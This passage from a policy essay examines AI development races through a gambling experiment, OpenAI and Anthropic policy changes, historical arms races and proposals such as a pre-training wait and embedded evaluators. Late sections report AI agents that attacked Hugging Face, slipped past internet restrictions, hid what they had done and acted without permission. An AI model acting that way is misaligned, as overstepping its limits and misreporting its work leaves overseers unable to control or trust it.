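Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Volunteers recruited online played in pairs, each representing a technology company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points immediately. If one player chose Unsafe and the other Safe, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2.

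The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one. The player who had moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2. But each Unsafe choice the winner had made increased their risk of a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the game. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half of that. The researchers set the maximum at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs. Their main statistical analysis covers 338 people.

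Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general willingness to gamble to predict their choices. The results supported neither. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict whether they chose Unsafe. In a version the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

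The game's rules may partly explain why raising the maximum risk made so little difference. In a nine-round game against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice would win the race, and even in the 90% version it would carry only a 10% risk of a setback. Players could therefore take a small risk without coming near the maximum.

Fernández Domingos and Han also found that people chose Unsafe more often after their rival had done so. In the main analysis, the odds were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on which other factors they accounted for. In the analysis they had planned in advance, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

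The finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was behind chose Unsafe more often than the player who was ahead, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or reversed. The researchers found these patterns by searching the data, so confirming them requires a new experiment. The researchers also warn that the patterns are correlations, since each player's choices depend on the whole history of the game.

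These results apply to AI laboratories and governments only to a limited extent. The volunteers could lose only what they had earned in the game, a few pounds at most, while an AI catastrophe would also harm people who had no say in the race. A company has lawyers, regulators, customers and a reputation to protect, and a state contains many more actors. But a laboratory's leaders may feel far more pressure than someone playing for £2. The most important limitation is that every pair competed under the same rules. Nobody played without a rival or for a smaller prize, so the experiment can't show that competition makes people act less safely. It gives some support to the narrower idea that people tend to respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves.

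### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Two of the leading companies have written such a response into their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets rules for models that could cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and it now addresses what happens if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), “we may adjust our requirements.”

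Fortune (2025) reported that the line drew criticism, but OpenAI attached conditions to it. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this, publicly acknowledge its own change, and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and have evidence that they are. OpenAI says this last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. It would work between two companies with the same rule, because neither could go below the other. It offers less protection when a competitor has almost no safeguards, because OpenAI could then weaken its own considerably and still meet the condition.

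The reasoning behind the clause applies better to some dangers than to others. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a competitor's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing. But if a competitor builds a self-improving system that it can't control, OpenAI's system becomes no safer. A second uncontrolled system would add to the danger, so the condition about overall risk ought to rule out an adjustment in that case. The clause allows OpenAI to respond to competitors, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has lowered any safeguard. In its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI said it would continue to use the Preparedness Framework.

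In February 2026, Anthropic removed a unilateral commitment to pause development from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2023 policy had committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, “the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace”, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It admitted that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make such commitments “if competitors are blazing ahead”, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions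 to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Some of the safeguards it had expected to need later might be impossible for one company. The highest security standard proposed by the research organisation RAND, which is supposed to stop the most capable state hackers, would probably require government help. And American politics had turned towards competitiveness, so the government action Anthropic had hoped for was slow to come.

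Anthropic replaced the old commitment with promises that depend on its competitors. They apply to highly capable models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

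In the first of these promises, Anthropic commits to being careful, but only as far as its lead allows, which is what Amodei later proposed for the United States. The leader in the Armstrong model behaves similarly. Anthropic has not promised any delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is the most dangerous situation in the model.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its word, and some have concluded that no company's safety commitments are worth much. The policy change is good evidence that competition affects what companies are willing to promise, but weaker evidence about what they do. Anthropic said it would maintain or improve its protections against misuse for biological and chemical weapons, and it added a requirement to publish a report on the risks of its models every three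 to six months. Competition would also have been a convenient explanation for a company that wanted fewer constraints for commercial reasons.

### Competition that raises standards

Anthropic argues that competition can also make companies safer. It hoped its 2023 policy would start the race to the top that Amodei describes, and it says this partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Some companies also introduced filters like Anthropic's against requests for help with biological weapons.

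OpenAI's 2025 framework supports part of this account. In its footnotes, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track. OpenAI also promises to halt further development of a model with critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards, a commitment similar to the one Anthropic made in 2023. But governments also influenced Anthropic's competitors. They held their first global AI safety summit in November 2023, two months after Anthropic published its policy, which gave companies a reason to show that they were acting on safety.

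The evidence for a race to the top is strongest for precautions that do little harm to a company's business. A company can copy a testing procedure or a type of report without falling behind, and a filter that blocks a few dangerous requests hardly affects most customers. Companies also compete to prevent failures that their customers notice, such as an AI agent leaking passwords. They have much less to gain commercially from preventing a catastrophe that would hurt everyone, including people who never bought their products. A pause would hurt a company's business more than any other precaution, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before the promise had ever required it to do so.

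The argument that restriction would hand the lead to China also affects how much companies can do alone. Anthropic cited Washington's focus on competitiveness as one reason it could no longer rely on government rules to bind its competitors, and without such rules it was unwilling to bind itself. But some standards that companies copied from each other have since become law. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Developers in those places cannot abandon a framework just because a competitor has none. As Anthropic describes them, the laws require a company to publish how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, which is much less than requiring it to stop when the risks are too high.

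## What earlier technology races show

Governments have chosen between speed and restraint before, mostly when developing weapons. Each case raises the same four questions: whether the rival was really racing, what difference speed or restraint made, who gained, and how historians know. The answers mainly help test two premises of the argument against restriction, that rivals keep going when one country slows down and that the leading country's values prevail.

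### The German atomic bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in the winter of 1938–39. Refugees from Nazi Europe, including Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, urged the American government to develop a bomb before Germany could. The resulting Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American economic output in its peak year.

Germany was a serious competitor at first. According to the historian Mark Walker, the German and American projects achieved similar results until the summer of 1942. But the German army had already concluded that the research could not affect the outcome of the war, and had handed it to a civilian agency. In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, told a military delegation that he was sceptical about a bomb, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an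 atomic bomb*. That same month, the American physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. Germany continued its reactor research but never built the factories that a bomb required.

Historians know this from captured documents and from the conversations of ten German scientists, whom the British held and secretly recorded at Farm Hall, a country house, in 1945. After hearing about Hiroshima, one suggested that German physicists had not wanted to succeed. Another called this absurd. Heisenberg said they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask for 120,000 workers in 1942, according to Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*. An article in Physics World describes a German device that was supposed to use nuclear reactions, but it isn't clear that it worked, and it would not have made up for the missing factories.

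Walker thinks that without the fear of a German bomb, there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945 and no nuclear arms race straight afterwards. The United States gained a four-year monopoly and used the bomb against Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme. The Soviet Union also gained, by spying. *Notes on Dark Sun* quotes a Soviet physicist who found about 10,000 pages of reports, most of them American, in the secret police's safes after the war.

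Haydn Belfield, who researches extreme risks, argues that scientists helped create a terrible weapon, the atomic bomb, because they wrongly believed they were in a race, and he fears that AI researchers could make the same mistake about China. Critics reply that this is hindsight, because nobody in the United States could rule out a Nazi bomb in 1942, and losing a real race to Hitler would have been far worse than running an unnecessary one. Belfield largely accepts this. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, makes a milder version of the argument and says the scientists were surely right to start in 1942, given what they knew.

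Continuing the race after the evidence changed is harder to defend. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, would not rely on this. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes him as saying that he had to assume a full German effort until he had positive knowledge to the contrary. Spies can rarely prove that something does not exist, so this rule kept the race going until Allied troops had occupied Germany, and the project continued even after that.

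Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, when it became evident that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, Rotblat asked to go home, and he sailed on Christmas Eve. He was the only scientist to leave for this reason. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that most colleagues with similar doubts stayed because they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Security officials forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so his example could not influence anyone.

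### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American officials came to believe there was a "missile gap", a Soviet lead large enough to allow a surprise attack that would destroy most American bombers on the ground. One official estimate projected that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961.

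Satellite photographs then showed how wrong this was. In September 1961, the intelligence agencies put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, according to the State Department's declassified *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). The head of Air Force intelligence dissented, estimating about 50. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the time, later gave the Soviet total as four. By every figure except the Air Force's, the United States was ahead, with about 40 launchers of its own.

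The Soviet Union was nevertheless building missiles. According to the 1961 estimate, Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their bulky first ICBMs and to develop a smaller model quickly. They already had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe. By October 1963 they had 105 to 120 working ICBM launchers, according to a later estimate published by the State Department. American experts had correctly predicted a large Soviet force but expected it too early.

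This weakens Belfield's claim that the American sprint may have brought large missile forces forward by about five years. Construction at one of the main Soviet sites began in autumn 1959, when the United States had only just started to deploy its own missiles. The sprint probably gave the United States two or three years with far more ICBMs than the Soviet Union. The United States did not slow down when it discovered its mistake, just as the Manhattan Project had not.

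The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the early American estimates of the Soviet ICBM programme “reasonable, although erroneous”. But British analysts judged the programme more accurately from much the same raw intelligence, so the error came partly from American assumptions. The Air Force, whose estimates were the highest, also stood to receive many of the new missiles. Soviet leaders added to the error by boasting about their missile production, which gained them prestige for a few years but also provoked a large American build-up.

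In the late 1950s, American analysts misjudged what the Soviet government wanted and how much it intended to invest in missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that AI invites the same mistake because software is harder to inspect than missiles and a country can easily fake progress. Public tests limit this danger for released models, but they don't show what a government wants or how much it intends to invest.

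### The hydrogen bomb

The race to build the hydrogen bomb was real, and prominent scientists proposed restraint. A hydrogen bomb uses the explosion of an atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to fuse light ones. Its power has no natural upper limit. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the physicist Edward Teller and several allies called for a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super.

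The US Atomic Energy Commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of Los Alamos. The General Advisory Committee (1949) opposed an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, although it gave such an effort a better than even chance of success within five years. Six members wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally and hoped this example would help to limit war. If the Soviet Union built one anyway, they wrote, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective for retaliation as a hydrogen bomb. Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi proposed inviting other countries to join the United States in a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought instruments would very probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

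President Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, after a meeting that lasted seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build it, and when his advisers nodded, he said the United States had no choice. The United States tested a 10-megaton device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb of a few hundred kilotons in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

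*"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020) dates the Soviet push for a hydrogen bomb to June 1948, after the spy Klaus Fuchs had sent Moscow a detailed report on American ideas, so it did not begin as a reply to Truman's 1950 decision to pursue the weapon. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who became the Soviet counterpart of Teller and later won the Nobel Peace Prize as a dissident, joined the work that summer. In 1989 he wrote that Stalin's government would never have given up the weapon, and that it would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness and taken advantage of it.

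Sakharov's testimony is strong evidence against the six advisers' hope that other countries would follow an American example. He knew the Soviet programme from the inside and had no reason to flatter Stalin. But he would not have been among those making the decision, and he wrote four decades later.

The physicist Herbert York, who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, worked out in his book *The Advisors* and in the article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* what the United States would have lost if the Soviet Union had ignored American restraint. He described two alternative histories. In both, the United States holds back until the Soviet test of August 1953 and then starts a crash programme of its own.

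- In the worst plausible case, the Soviet Union still tests its true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. York estimated that the United States would have tested one between September 1955 and April 1956, helped by better computers and by its continuing work on smaller fusion experiments.
- In the most probable case, the Soviet test comes only in 1957 or 1958. Soviet scientists would not have known from the American explosion of 1952 that a much better design existed, and could not have studied its fallout for clues.

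York argued that a difference of a few months would hardly have mattered, because a country typically needs several years to turn a prototype into a large number of weapons. The United States also had atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton model it tested in 1952.

Sakharov and York can therefore both be right. Stalin would probably have tried to exploit American restraint, but would probably have gained very little. Soviet records, which became widely available only from 1995, make York's worst case somewhat more likely than he thought. Gorelik says Sakharov found the successful design independently, after his colleagues had abandoned a dead-end approach borrowed from the Americans. Even in York's worst case, though, the United States would have been at most five months behind.

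McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, accepted York's technical argument in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books, but not its politics. He thought any president who renounced the hydrogen bomb would have suffered politically if the Soviet Union had then appeared to get it first. Bundy thought Truman chose correctly between the two options he had, but nobody offered him a third, a mutual ban on testing hydrogen bombs, which would have built on Fermi and Rabi's idea. Neither country could be sure of having a working weapon without a test, and each could detect the other's large tests from a distance. Bundy blamed the omission on secrecy, which kept the debate to a small group of officials with fixed positions. No American asked Stalin about a ban, so it is unknown whether he would have agreed.

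### Biological weapons

The United States gave up a whole class of weapons on its own in November 1969, when President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed. His advisers considered the weapons unpredictable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. They also saw that germs are cheap, so a country that developed them as weapons would show poorer enemies how to threaten it. In 1972 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a treaty that banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but did not provide for inspections.

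The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. It employed tens of thousands of people, and much of it operated behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too, but the Americans had stopped. The race was imaginary, like the missile gap that American officials had believed in. The programme's managers also had laboratories, budgets and careers to protect, which gave them a reason to keep believing in the race.

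Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme after anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat. They learned the programme's scale only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

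This is the best historical example for people who expect rivals to exploit restraint. The Soviet Union signed a treaty, broke it for about twenty years and got far ahead in the forbidden technology. Yet it gained no known usable advantage, and the known victims of the weapons were Soviet citizens. Because it denied having the weapons, it could not use them to threaten or deter anyone. Using them in a war against NATO would have risked nuclear retaliation.

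The result might have been worse in a full-scale war, for which the Soviet Union had developed the weapons. Western countries had also prepared their defences less than they would have if they had known about the weapons. Nixon's restraint did the United States little harm because it had a better deterrent, and because leading in biological weapons gives a country very little power in peacetime.

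### The supersonic airliner

Countries also raced to build a supersonic airliner. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, which could fly at twice the speed of sound, and the Soviet Union was developing the similar Tu-144. President Kennedy announced an American competitor in 1963, and Boeing later won the contract to build it with government money. In March 1971 Congress stopped the funding because of the cost, the noise and fears for the environment. Supporters had warned that ending the project would mean giving up American leadership in aviation.

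The United States did give up on building a supersonic airliner, while Britain and France continued with Concorde and the Soviet Union with the Tu-144. Concorde entered airline service in 1976, but only 14 flew for airlines, all with British Airways and Air France. The Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. Fuel became much more expensive after 1973, and British and French taxpayers recovered very little of what they had spent on development. Boeing meanwhile sold large numbers of its slower and much cheaper 747.

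American rules also limited the winner, Concorde. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over its territory, which closed most American routes to the plane. The United States had stopped building supersonic airliners, but it could still decide how others used them in a large and valuable market.

Concorde gave Europe some experience in building airliners across national borders, which may have helped Airbus become Boeing's main competitor. Congress was partly lucky when it stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, since nobody could be sure then that oil prices would rise so sharply. The case is well documented because airlines published their fleets and governments debated the costs openly. It shows that the most advanced product can fail commercially. Unlike Concorde, AI is already widely used, with more than a billion users.

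### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned large new fleets of battleships. Each country could see that the race was real, because battleships take years to build in shipyards that foreigners can watch. The race was also ruinously expensive, with the Japanese navy taking nearly a third of the national budget in 1921.

In February 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that limited the total tonnage of their battleships. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The countries scrapped many ships, some of them half built, and agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years. American codebreakers had read Japan's telegrams during the negotiations, so the American delegation knew that Japan was demanding 70%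 of the American total but would accept 60%.

The limits on battleships mostly held. Apart from two British ships that the treaty allowed, none of the three largest navies began a new battleship until 1937. All three saved a great deal of money. Japan arguably gained the most security, because the United States had a far larger economy and could easily have outbuilt Japan, as it did in the 1940s.

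After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, the competition moved to ships that the treaty restricted less. It limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies built cruisers of the maximum size until another treaty limited the number in 1930. It also let the United States and Japan turn unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers, and carriers mattered more than battleships in the Pacific war.

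The treaty ended for political reasons. Many Japanese naval officers considered Japan's lower limit a humiliation, and their influence grew after 1930. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty at the end of 1936. The treaty had no inspections, and Japan had already built some cruisers heavier than it declared, but better inspections would not have kept Japan in a treaty it openly wanted to leave.

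A limit that served Japan's material interests failed partly because it fixed Japan's rank. American proposals to slow AI only as far as the American lead allows have a similar weakness. China might be safer under such an arrangement than in an unrestricted race and still refuse to accept permanent second place.

### What so few cases can support

People remember races that ended in dangerous weapons better than they remember weapons that nobody built. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas tried to correct for this by surveying technologies that governments or inventors delayed or abandoned. Between 31 and 38 countries considered or started nuclear weapons programmes, and most of them gave up. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped plans for radioactive dust as a weapon. Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as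 powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, was never built.

Maas thinks historians and the public underestimate how often restraint happens. An abandoned project leaves few traces, and later observers tend to assume it would never have worked. The reasons for restraint in the survey vary greatly. Some governments held back because they worried about risks, treaties or public opinion, and others because they ran out of money, lost interest or had officials who quarrelled. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Only some of these cases are evidence that a government will knowingly give up a technology it considers valuable.

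Slowing a technology in one country also doesn't necessarily slow it worldwide, and many of Maas's examples concern only one or two countries. The Soviet Union cancelled an early computer network, and the internet grew out of American research instead. Japan's rulers banned firearms for 250 years while gunmakers elsewhere kept improving them. The ten countries that restricted embryonic stem cell research mostly lost ground to others. To find out whether restraint delayed a technology everywhere, historians would have to compare when it arrived with when it would have arrived without restraint. York tried this for the hydrogen bomb, but few others have done anything similar.

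These cases also don't show how often countries imagine races. Belfield chose two memorable mistakes as warnings and does not claim that they are typical. Other mistakes include the supposed "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when American estimates put Soviet long-range bombers in the hundreds. But countries also underestimate their rivals. Most American atomic scientists had predicted that the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build an atomic bomb, and it took four. Officials and members of Congress were still shocked, because they thought of the Soviet Union as technologically backward.

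The cases suggest that being second is sometimes harmless because a country has something else to rely on. The United States could rely on atomic bombs if it had no hydrogen bomb, on nuclear weapons if it had no biological weapons, and on the 747 if it had no supersonic airliner. A government considering a restriction on AI should ask what else it could rely on if a rival went ahead. Nuclear weapons would still deter an invasion, and a large stock of chips would let a country run many slightly weaker AI systems, but neither would obviously protect it against a rival's much better cyberattacks.

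### Where AI differs

Governments owned the weapons programmes and were their only customers, so a president or a legislature could end one with a single decision. Private companies develop frontier AI, and several compete within the same country. If one company stops, its staff and investors can move to another. Maas points out that restraint was easier in the past when a single institution controlled a technology, the public disliked it, and developers faced a long and uncertain path with nothing to sell along the way. All three conditions are weaker or absent for AI.

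Restraint is harder when a technology makes money. Oppenheimer's committee could tell Truman that the hydrogen bomb had no known peaceful use, but a government that halts AI gives up medical research, productivity and tax revenue as well as military power. The airliner is a closer comparison because it was a commercial product, but Congress cancelled it before it earned anything, while OpenAI alone already takes in tens of billions of dollars a year. Companies with that much income can also lobby against a restriction, and they have reason to exaggerate how close their foreign competitors are.

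Followers also copy AI much faster than they copied nuclear bombs. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first atomic bomb, despite having thousands of pages of stolen documents, because it still had to mine uranium and build factories. It tested a true hydrogen bomb three years after the United States did. AI companies have followed each other's advances within months, and a thief who stole a finished model's weights would have the model immediately.

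Copying also makes followers depend on the leader. York thought the Soviet hydrogen bomb would have come two or three years later if American scientists had not shown that a better design existed. Distillation gives Chinese AI companies far more help than that, as long as they can do it.

None of these older technologies helped design its successor. York could treat a few months' delay as unimportant because a new bomb took years to deploy and did not speed up the next one. If AI systems take over most AI research, the leader could move further ahead during those months, and York's reassurance would no longer apply.

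## How coordinated restraint could work, and what has been tried

A country can keep its lead if its rivals slow down with it. If the United States and China both developed AI at half speed, the gap in ability between them would stay the same, and Chinese companies would need 14 months instead of seven to reach today's American level.

Coordinated restraint is difficult because it depends on trust. In the Trust world that Roussel and colleagues describe, each country pauses only if it expects the other to pause too. An agreement can create that expectation if it limits something outsiders can check and if a country would gain little by cheating in secret. Amodei wants such agreements among American companies, among democracies, and between democracies and China.

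### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for American laws on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The laws would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

- Companies would assess a model's risks before they train it, use it internally or sell it, and would publish serious incidents.
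- Government agencies, or testers they approve, would test and audit models. The authorities could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would have almost the same access as employees.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
- Models above a certain level of capability would have to meet a matching standard of safety and security. The authorities could stop the training or release of a model that did not.

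The waiting period limits how quickly a company can use each new model to build the next. Without it, a company can put a strong model to work on its successor as soon as the model is finished, and the successor can then do the same. Amodei fears that AI may soon be able to run this loop without people. The wait gives human researchers time to study each model before it helps build another, and the company can still do research with its older models in the meantime.

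The gain from cheating depends on how much better the new model is at research. If it made research 20% faster than the old model did, a company that secretly ignored a 90-day wait would gain about 18 days with each generation. If it doubled the speed of research, the company would gain 90 days. The rule would slow companies only a little while AI helps modestly with research, but much more once AI does most of it, which is also when companies would have the most reason to break the rule.

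Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which in the 20% example would delay it by less than three days. It has also moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve alignment. It has transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continue.

### Evaluators inside the companies

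Outsiders can't tell from a company's products whether it is obeying a speed limit, because the limit applies to models the company uses internally, so checking requires people with access inside the company. Anthropic described its first arrangement for this in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, each of which works within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

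Other experts want governments to make such access compulsory. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) describes a University of Cambridge paper in which 22 scientists and other experts, including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, ask policymakers to place auditors in frontier companies.

Zvi Mowshowitz calls the original commitment excellent but says the companies have not fully kept it. Even a company with nothing shameful to hide has trade secrets, so giving outsiders real employee-like access is expensive and annoying. He also doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. Tests have the same weakness unless someone is required to act on a bad result. Amodei's proposal would partly address this by letting the authorities block a model, but it sets no threshold for doing so.

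The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the simpler complaint about Anthropic's delay that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already told investors about it in October, in a prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. But to check a speed limit, evaluators would need access to training schedules and to records of what each model is used for.

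### Whether competitors slowed when OpenAI did

OpenAI slowed down several times in the summer and autumn of 2026, which gives some evidence of how competitors respond. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a new system that watches models during training for signs of unauthorised access or theft. The system adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors. If it added that much to all of OpenAI's work, the company would lose a little under a month of progress by IFP's estimates, a much longer delay than ordinary safety tests cause.

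In September OpenAI paused training on its most capable models because an agent had used a gap in its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. On 28 September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model was more capable than its predecessor but less honest about what it had done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. On the same day the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had spontaneously carried out cyberattacks in simulations much more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026).

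Competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic did postpone its next training run, and it has paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. But it gave its own security and alignment work as the reason and did not mention OpenAI's example. Google has shown no public sign of slowing.

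Release dates are weak evidence of the pace of research, since companies had probably trained most of these models before OpenAI's September announcements. OpenAI stopped because of faults in its own systems, and it offered competitors nothing in return for stopping too. Still, the episode fits the company version of the argument. One company's pause did not visibly stop the others, and it is hard to see why it would have without a rule that applied to all of them.

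### Competition law and the charge of a cartel

American competition law forbids competitors to agree to restrict their output, and a joint promise to train fewer or weaker models might count as such an agreement. A company may still stop on its own, as OpenAI did, and companies may lobby Congress together. For other cooperation on safety, Amodei suggests that governments host the discussions and grant limited exemptions, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. A law that imposed the waiting period directly would avoid the problem because companies would not need to make an agreement with each other.

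It would not remove the suspicion that such rules protect established companies from newcomers. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, shares that suspicion and adds that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never how to align the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

The point about officials is good, and the order that shut off Fable 5 in June showed how suddenly they can use such power. The point about newcomers is weaker. A start-up far from the frontier would have no new duties, though one that got there would face them all at once. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have obeyed every rule. A company mainly trying to protect itself would ask for the opposite.

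Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day the essay came out, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Investors may have expected the rules to help Anthropic, or may only have thought a six-week delay would cost it little. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is poor evidence for either explanation.

### An agreement among democracies

Nearly all frontier AI companies outside China are now American, so an agreement among democracies would slow few developers beyond those an American law would already cover. It would mainly keep companies from moving restricted work abroad. If Canada, Britain and the European Union adopted the same waiting period as the United States, an American company could not avoid it by opening a laboratory there. Allies also control much of the hardware supply that frontier developers depend on. The Netherlands makes the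 most advanced chipmaking machines, Taiwan makes most of the chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory.

Some of the rules and institutions needed for coordinated restraint already exist. The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks from the largest general-purpose models they sell in Europe, wherever they trained them. The American and British testing bodies already examine frontier models, including Chinese ones, and could compare results. A government that cheated by not enforcing the rules would gain investment and jobs from the companies it attracted. Governments would be tempted to do this, but it would pose little threat to their allies' security.

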